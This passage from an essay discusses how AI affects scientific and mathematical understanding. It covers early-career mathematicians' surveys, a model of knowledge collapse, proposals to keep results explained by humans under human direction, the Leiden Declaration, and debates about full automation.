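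If detailed work suggests what to ask next, it may do so even when a machine does the work. People would then still get new questions, but might not be able to tell which were worth pursuing. The range of questions could also narrow if everyone consulted the same few systems, as topics seem to have narrowed in research that uses AI. There is no comparison over several years of how much further work grew out of questions from machines and from people.

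### Successors

A field can pass on its skills and questions only if young researchers stay in it. In October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff at MIT published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released its 722 papers.

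DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports on a survey that began in one department and spread to others. More than three quarters of respondents said that the speed of AI was draining their motivation for research. Over half of those who used AI in their research didn't like using it, yet more than 60 per cent paid for it themselves. About 17 per cent of all respondents spent $200 a month from a student's or postdoc's income on ChatGPT's most expensive version. DeepTech attributes this largely to fear of falling behind in the competition to publish.

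The survey probably overstates the problem, since worried people had more reason to answer it and pass it on. If they were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, a result of 70 per cent would correspond to a true figure of about 44 per cent, which is still a lot. Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) quotes part of the question, which was about the probability of continuing. The answers therefore combine how much people want to stay with how likely they think they are to get a job. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3 per cent expected academic posts to become harder to find.

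Researchers also have reasons to leave other than AI. Harris writes that American universities cut about 200 doctoral places in mathematics this year. AAU, an association of research universities, describes a March 2025 survey of 916 young biomedical researchers whose career plans had shifted after changes in government policy. Nobody yet knows how many of the mathematicians thinking of leaving will do so.

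Harris has another objection, which would hold even if they all stayed. He argues that mathematicians do mathematics because they like it, and that it is a rare case of unalienated labour, work whose purpose and results belong to the people who do it. He contrasts this with an email offering his department $185 to $400 an hour to help train an AI model for an unnamed firm. He thinks mathematical understanding depends on a shared culture in which people give their reasons away freely and trust one another to argue in good faith, and that replacing this culture with a commercial imitation would be a loss even if people still got new theorems. He wrote this a few months before the Riemann proof, and mentioned that many mathematicians had nightmares about a million-line proof of that conjecture.

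He explains well what mathematicians would lose, but less well why anyone else should pay to prevent it. Mathematicians could keep doing mathematics for pleasure, as people still play chess although programs beat every human player, but few could afford to spend ten years learning a field without pay. And if AI solves the open problems, which is part of what worries Tao, students will have fewer to learn from.

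Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect society to go on needing people who can understand and explain mathematics, and think the profession will come to value this more than being first to prove a theorem. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and many were also optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future. Daniel Litt told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that human expertise in mathematics might be "totally lost", but he considers that unlikely. However, students have to choose a career before they know whether the profession will change, so a field could lose a generation while its senior members are still working out what to hire people for.

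### A model of knowledge collapse

Economists have tried to work out when losses like these would lead to further losses. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which AI can improve everyone's decisions today and still destroy the knowledge those decisions depend on.

A doctor treating a patient needs general knowledge, such as how the disease works, and particular knowledge, such as this patient's symptoms. In the model, particular knowledge is useless without general knowledge. When she puts effort into a difficult case, she learns about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. She ignores that contribution when she decides how hard to work, because it doesn't benefit her. AI gives her information about the patient but adds nothing to general knowledge, which also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments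 appear.

If AI tells a doctor most of what she needs to know about a patient, she puts in less effort. Doctors as a group then add less to general medical knowledge, which makes knowledge about individual patients less useful, so the next generation of doctors has even less reason to make an effort. Whether general knowledge eventually disappears depends on how strongly doctors' effort responds to its reward.

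Let X be the precision of general knowledge now, X′ its precision in the next period, A what people add, and d how much the world changes in between. Then

1/X′ = 1/(X + A) + d

When X is small, people must add about dX² to keep it constant. If X halves, they need to add only a quarter as much, because they have less to keep up to date. But they also have less reason to make an effort. In the model, the reward for effort is roughly proportional to √X when X is small, so halving X cuts it by about 29 per cent.

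The elasticity of effort, ε, says how much people respond: if the reward falls by 1 per cent, effort falls by about ε per cent. When X halves, effort is multiplied by

(1/√2)^ε

When ε = 2, effort falls to a half, which is more than the quarter needed to keep knowledge from falling, so knowledge recovers. When ε = 6, effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps falling. The dividing line is ε = 4, where effort falls to exactly a quarter.

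In the basic model, if ε is above 4, there is a threshold for AI's accuracy about particular facts. Below the threshold, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge keeps it, and one that starts with too little loses it all. Above the threshold, every society ends up with none, and a small improvement in AI can be enough to cause this change. If ε is below 4, there is no threshold, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, and both general knowledge and welfare approach zero as accuracy increases without limit.

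Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured ε. A value of 4 seems high, because it means that a 10 per cent cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third. Most estimates of the equivalent figure for working hours and pay are well below 1. Curiosity and professional rules also keep people learning when the reward alone would not. The 4 comes from the model's particular equations, and other reasonable equations would give a different number.

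The best real-world evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions posted there fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites. This fits the model, because people who get a private answer leave nothing for the next person to read. But some discussion may have moved to places researchers can't see. Kallel and El Louadi also note that people may spend the time they save on harder problems, which could add to general knowledge.

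Several changes to the assumptions would weaken or prevent the collapse:

- AI might produce general knowledge itself. If it does, some knowledge always remains, though it may be little. Acemoglu and colleagues mention proof checking as a field where machines can do this, because they can test their own results.
- AI might be good enough at collecting and spreading what people learn to make up for their reduced effort.
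- People might work on general knowledge separately, as researchers with a salary do. The less it depends on effort put into particular cases, the higher ε has to be for a collapse, and if it doesn't depend on that effort at all, there is none.
- Generations might overlap. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period, so no older people are there to teach younger ones.

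When an oracle gives instructions, the most doubtful assumption is that particular knowledge is useless without general knowledge. Aspirin works even for people who know no pharmacology. If AI gives complete instructions, a society could lose most of its general knowledge and still get good results, at least until it needed something the AI could not provide.

The model also doesn't distinguish knowing from understanding. In it, general knowledge is how accurately people can estimate something, and an oracle could supply that accuracy without explaining anything. So AI could prevent the collapse in the model even if nobody understood the answers. The recommended policy would be hard to carry out in any case. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarises the policy as a temporary ban on AI of this kind, followed by a permanent limit on its accuracy.

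### What happened to long division

People have long worried about losing skills. Plato has Socrates tell a story in which a king fears that writing will ruin people's memories. Most adults today seldom do long division, and society still functions. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that students who used them alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, except in the fourth grade. It is reasonable to ask why AI should be different.

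In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, when he noticed that his computers disagreed. He traced the error to division on Intel's new Pentium chip, which gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The chip looked up part of each division in a table, and five entries were missing. Because Nicely knew what the answers should be, and engineers at Intel understood the method well enough to repair it, everyone else could safely keep leaving long division to machines.

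Heidari and Mohseni make a similar point in general terms. When most people gave up a skill in the past, the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers or teachers, whom others could question. Earlier tools also took over only single steps, and people still judged the results. AI can take over the whole task, including the checking, without any person having the understanding it replaces. They accept that nobody understands everything, but ask whether the community as a whole is gaining or losing understanding.

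This answers the objection for long division, but a society can also lose some understanding completely without serious harm if it can recover that understanding when needed. Recovering Fogbank took years, and the engineers succeeded because they had learned chemistry and engineering on other problems. Losing one process was expensive but not a disaster. Losing the training that lets people work such things out would be far more serious, and people might not notice the loss until the machine failed or someone asked it a question it couldn't answer.

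## Who should do which part: proposals and objections

People have to decide in advance which scientific work to keep, or they could lose the ability to do science and not notice. In October 2026 Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, published the most developed proposal for what to keep. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, but not that it shares human values. Assuming such capable AI makes their case harder to argue, but it also means that a better model won't make the proposal out of date.

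### Three reasons and a test

Heidari and Mohseni hold that science has an aim that no amount of correct output can replace. People should understand the world as a community, and pass that understanding on. They give three reasons:

- Understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake.
- Understanding helps people catch failures, including those of the AI systems they rely on, which may not stay accurate on new problems.
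- A society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest what they don't understand.

They derive a two-part test from these. The first part, understanding, allows people to hand a task to AI only if scientists as a group can still explain, defend and challenge the results themselves, and will keep the skills to do so. The second, direction, requires accountable people to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean, with the public and funders setting the goals and researchers judging hypotheses and methods.

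Which parts AI should do depends on the field. In a review of existing studies, AI may find and sort the papers, because the understanding comes mainly from putting them together. An ethnographer, who studies a community by living in it, can't delegate the visits, because the research consists of the relationships formed during them. In mathematics, the test is the same for small and large results. The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma but not the main theorem. He asks two or three other models to find mistakes in a promising argument, then reads it critically himself. He would pass the test if he and his colleagues could defend the theorem afterwards.

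Nobody can see whether a researcher had an idea before asking an AI system for one. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want to check understanding in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers, where people have to defend their work. They also want beginners to work without AI on the parts that build skill until they are competent. This fits the studies of programmers and students described earlier.

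### Verified and understood

Heidari and Mohseni call a result *verified* if someone has checked it by a method the field accepts, such as repeating an experiment or running a proof through Lean. It is *understood* if scientists can also explain, defend and contest it. The Riemann proof, which mathematicians are still digesting, is verified but not yet understood. They propose four rules for such results:

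- A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether anyone can explain why it holds.
- Authors who rely on an unexplained result say so.
- Funders pay for the work of explaining results, and universities give credit for it.
- Researchers first explain the results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many others depend on, and those that affect decisions about what to pursue.

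Understanding comes in degrees, so two labels are too few. Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians accepted the four-colour theorem partly because people had designed the strategy and understood the program that checked the cases. But nobody had followed every case, so neither label describes the proof well. A sentence saying which parts people can explain would be more useful than a label.

### A drug that nobody can explain

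Suppose an AI system proposes a drug for a deadly heart condition, and nobody knows how the drug works. Patients and funders have made the condition a priority, and a named researcher has chosen this drug from thousands of candidates to test. In a trial with 2,000 patients, 200 of the 1,000 who receive a placebo die within a year, compared with 150 of the 1,000 who receive the drug. The drug prevents about one death for every 20 people treated. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in the death rate runs from about 1.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

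Once regulators approve the drug, doctors can prescribe it to patients like those in the trial. Heidari and Mohseni need no exception to allow this. Statisticians can explain why a randomised trial supports the claim that the drug saves lives, and critics can look for faults in the trial. Nobody can yet defend a claim about why the drug works, so the paper labels the result as verified but not understood. If another team argues that the drug should also help children, it has to say that its argument rests on an unexplained result.

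The next step is to find out which molecules in the body the drug acts on, and why 150 patients died despite taking it. AI can do much of this work too, as long as people end up with an explanation they can use. A good sign that they have one would be if they could predict which patients the drug won't help and confirm this in a new trial. A drug that millions of people will take for decades should be explained before a cream they will use for a week. Explanations can take a long time. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't discover how it relieves pain until 1971, so it would have gone without the second label for about 70 years.

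Heidari and Mohseni make an exception for emergencies such as an epidemic, when people might want AI to run the experiments and interpret the results without waiting for anyone to follow the reasoning. They would allow this, with people still setting the goals, if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives agree to it democratically, the researchers disclose it, and explaining the results later takes priority.

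These conditions may be hard to apply. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so one could call the stakes exceptional in much of medicine, and the exception could become normal practice. A democratic decision also takes too long in an epidemic. Governments could reduce both problems by agreeing beforehand on what counts as an emergency.

### Which replies hold

Critics can object that more people will die if research is slower. The best reply comes from the drug example, where patients don't have to wait for the explanation. This answers most of the objection, but explaining the drug still takes money and scientists that could have gone into finding another one. If the same budget could produce a second drug that saves 1,000 lives a year, the explanation would need to prevent harm or lead to new treatments on a similar scale, or be worth the money for some other reason.

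Heidari and Mohseni accept that there is a drawback and say their three reasons justify it. To anyone who doubts that understanding is valuable in itself, this only repeats the claim. The reason about failures is easier to test, because historians could count how often knowing a drug's mechanism has led to a safer drug. But if AI is better than people at science, it may also be better at diagnosing failures. People would then be needed mainly as an independent check on it.

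A second objection is that scientists already depend on experts they can't follow. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen (2023) points out in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that, on the usual view, this dependence requires trust between people who can be held accountable, which an opaque AI system can't provide. Ortmann (2025) answers in *Of Opaque Oracles* that biologists, for example, can rely on AlphaFold2's predictions without trusting anyone to understand its inner workings, provided they have established that it is reliable.

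Heidari and Mohseni reply, much as they do about lost skills, that others can question a human expert, whereas perhaps nobody understands the AI's answer. The difference is real, but Ortmann could ask why it matters if the predictions are right. Heidari and Mohseni answer that reliability may be enough for knowledge but that understanding is a separate aim, which assumes the point in dispute.

A better answer is that predictions have to be checked against experiments. Biologists know that AlphaFold2 is reliable because they compared its predictions with protein shapes that other biologists had measured. To do the same for an unfamiliar kind of protein, somebody has to be able to run the experiments and judge them. Even people who don't care about understanding for its own sake therefore have a reason to keep those skills, although the checking doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

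AI systems might also come to count as members of the scientific community. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez and colleagues, 2026) already describes them as "epistemic actors", though it calls for institutions to be redesigned around verification and accountability. If AI systems are members, their understanding might count as part of the community's.

Heidari and Mohseni first reply that the aim is human understanding, which an AI member's understanding would not serve. That follows from their definition and won't persuade anyone who thinks science aims at understanding in general. They also point out that AI systems have no reputation to lose and that a profession can't punish them as it punishes people. This is true now, but they accept that it could change. Their strongest reply is that people need to be able to check AI as long as nobody can confirm its reliability and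 aims without relying on AI. They concede that this would matter less if someone could give AI the right aims and prove they had done so.

Claude drafted the reply about membership from points that Heidari supplied, and the wording of the two-part test began as one of Claude's suggestions. Their own rules allow this, as long as they can defend the reply and the wording without Claude's help.

The last objection is that an AI system with a perfect model of what people value could choose research questions better than a committee. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to predicting an election. Even if a machine could always predict the winner, its prediction would not replace the vote, because a government's authority comes from citizens having deliberated and voted. People also form some of their values while they deliberate, so the machine might be predicting the result of a discussion that it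 had made unnecessary.

This reply holds up better than the others because it doesn't depend on any weakness in AI or on understanding being valuable in itself. But it is strongest where the public actually deliberates. A fairly small number of funders and scientists now choose most questions, and an AI system that had consulted everyone might represent the public better than they do. Heidari and Mohseni welcome such consultation as long as people make the final decision, give reasons and can reject the machine's proposal. That decision could still become a formality, since a busy official could approve the first proposal on the list and repeat the reasons the machine supplied.

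### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had proposed norms of their own a few months earlier. After a conference in Leiden in September 2025, a working group of 16 people, including Michael Harris, drafted the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). They published it on 2 June with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

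The signatories want mathematicians to disclose which tools they used, take responsibility for the correctness of their papers, and try to credit earlier work that a machine may have drawn on. Credit and authorship should go only to people. Journals and societies might require a human description of the central arguments a machine has found, and a formal proof where appropriate. Press releases should not replace peer review. The working group also suggests that preserving these values may sometimes be worth a delay in results.

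Delay is easier to defend in mathematics than in medicine, because patients rarely depend on how soon a proof becomes readable. So it makes sense for mathematicians to adopt stricter rules than Heidari and Mohseni propose for drugs.

Some of the declaration rests on the faults of AI in May 2026, such as proofs that look right but are not. Lean has since removed much of that worry where a complete formal proof exists and people have checked the statement. It has also weakened the norm that authors take responsibility for their proofs, which used to mean having understood them. An author can now vouch for a machine-checked proof without following it, so the requirement for a human description is more important than it was in June. The working group's concern that companies will steer research towards problems that suit their machines doesn't depend on AI making mistakes, so better models won't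 remove it.

Neither proposal binds the companies that produce many of the results. The working group acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in those companies' decisions. De Toffoli and Duede report a widespread view that AI firms have not respected several of the norms, including open science and human authorship. Universities, journals and funders have more control over the rewards they give, and the mathematician David Bessis would start with those rewards.

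### What mathematics should reward

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, April 2026) describes an unwritten code among mathematicians, under which a new definition earns no credit, an explanation counts against its author, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. Bessis thinks this worked as long as a hard proof was good evidence that its author had found a new idea. Now that AI can write proofs, a hard proof is much weaker evidence of that.

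Bessis's own career shows how the code distorts credit. He made his name by solving a well-known conjecture about certain groups of symmetries. He thinks a definition he used in the solution is better work than the solution itself, but he never sent a journal the paper that introduced it. The ideas in that paper later appeared in a 700-page book.

Bessis would reward concepts, clear explanations and what the mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls "canonization", turning a one-off formal proof into general, reusable parts of a library. For example, volunteers had spent years translating Maryna Viazovska's work on how densely balls can fill space in 8 and 24 dimensions into Lean when the start-up Math Inc used AI to finish first. The company got the credit, but its roughly 200,000 lines of code were no use as a foundation for other proofs, and the volunteers had little to gain from cleaning them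 up. They would have had a reason to continue if canonization earned as much credit as the first proof.

Bessis also proposes a scale for AI in mathematics, like the one for self-driving cars. A company whose system solved every test problem might have to announce that it had reached only level 3 out of 10, because the higher levels would require the system to create concepts and theories. Bessis accepts that the judgements would be subjective, since choosing the test problems is subjective too. A harder problem is that mathematicians would be grading their own competitors. He also wants the top levels to seem out of reach, which could make the scale look designed to protect mathematicians' pride.

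In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) suggests a different method, in which evaluators subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and give credit for the rest, such as choosing the problem, creating concepts and organising a theory. At the moment Guo and Bessis would reward many of the same people, but that could change as AI improves. In April Bessis thought that AI had almost no ability to canonize proofs, yet in November Claude helped to produce a more readable edition of the Riemann code. On Guo's method, a helpful definition loses its credit as soon as a machine could have written it. Bessis values a definition because it helps people think, which it does whoever writes it. That reason is better for deciding what mathematics should contain, though Guo's method may be better for deciding whom to hire.

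Bessis accepts some results that people can't explain. He thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion of computing on the equations for containing plasma, the very hot gas in a fusion reactor, if this brought fusion power sooner, even if the explanation took another century or two. He would not say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. His view of fusion is close to Heidari and Mohseni's view of drugs. People can use a reactor or a pill before anyone can explain it, whereas a theorem with no application has little to offer until someone understands it.

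### The case for full automation

Some people expect AI to take over both the discovery and the application. *The AI Scientist* (2026), from Canada's Vector Institute, argues that the number of trained researchers has always limited how many ideas people could test, and that it no longer has to. If AI can run thousands of projects at once, patients could get cures much sooner. The institute still expects researchers to choose the direction, but others go further. *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* (Margaret Harris, 2025) reports on a talk in which the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora looked ahead to AI systems that pose the questions, prove the theorems and review one another's papers. At the same meeting, fourteen months before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Yang-Hui He said he wanted to see a proof of it so much that he would accept mathematicians becoming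 "priests to oracles".

The programmer Fernando Borretti (2026) makes the prediction most bluntly in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*. He expects AI systems to discover new mathematics, other AI systems to use it in science, and others to turn the science into engineering. He says no person will need to understand any of it, and firms that pay people to understand will lose to firms that don't. He also expects AI to have better taste than people in choosing problems, to teach better, and to do the canonizing. He doesn't recommend this outcome, which he thinks would leave people living like pets, and he says they could still choose to prevent it.

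His argument about competition is weaker than it looks, because firms compete under rules. Skipping trials could save a drug company years, but the law would forbid it to sell the drug. Heidari and Mohseni's proposal would also cost firms little, since the explanation can come after the sale and public money can pay for it. Competition between countries is harder to control, because no government can make rules for all of them.

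Understanding could also disappear without any firm opposing it. *The Industrialization of Research* describes how a university might hire fewer doctoral students if AI can do in hours what a student does in three years. Each decision would make sense on its own, but eventually too few people would be left to check the machines.

Even with enough people, there may be too many results to explain, or they may be too strange. King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself researchers suggest* raises the possibility that AI will explore ideas so far from human intuition that scientists never catch up. If machines verified 1,000 results a year in some field and people could explain 100 of them, 9,000 would remain unexplained after ten years. Heidari and Mohseni's labels would record the backlog but not reduce it, and how much people understood would depend largely on which results they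 chose to explain.

Borretti dismisses the idea that mathematicians might change what they count as success, calling it moving the goalposts. Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, replies that this is part of their job. If someone invented alchemy at noon, he writes, nobody would blame appraisers for cutting the price of gold by evening. Most theorems have no direct use, so their importance depends on what people care about, and a machine can advise on that but can't decide it.

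The comparison accounts for mathematicians' prestige but not their pay, because appraisers can decide what gold is worth but can't make anyone hire them. Braverman gives a more practical argument for paying mathematicians. A society that leaves most thinking to machines needs people across government and industry who know enough mathematics to question the output, and mathematicians train those people. This argument is similar to Heidari and Mohseni's point about independent checks, and it gives people who don't enjoy mathematics a reason to pay for it.

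It would not cost much, either. Braverman estimates that the United States has about 8,000 academic research mathematicians. Even at $250,000 a year each, they would cost $2 billion, a fifth of what Bessis would spend on the plasma equations alone. It is less certain that 8,000 people could keep up with the machines well enough to check them.
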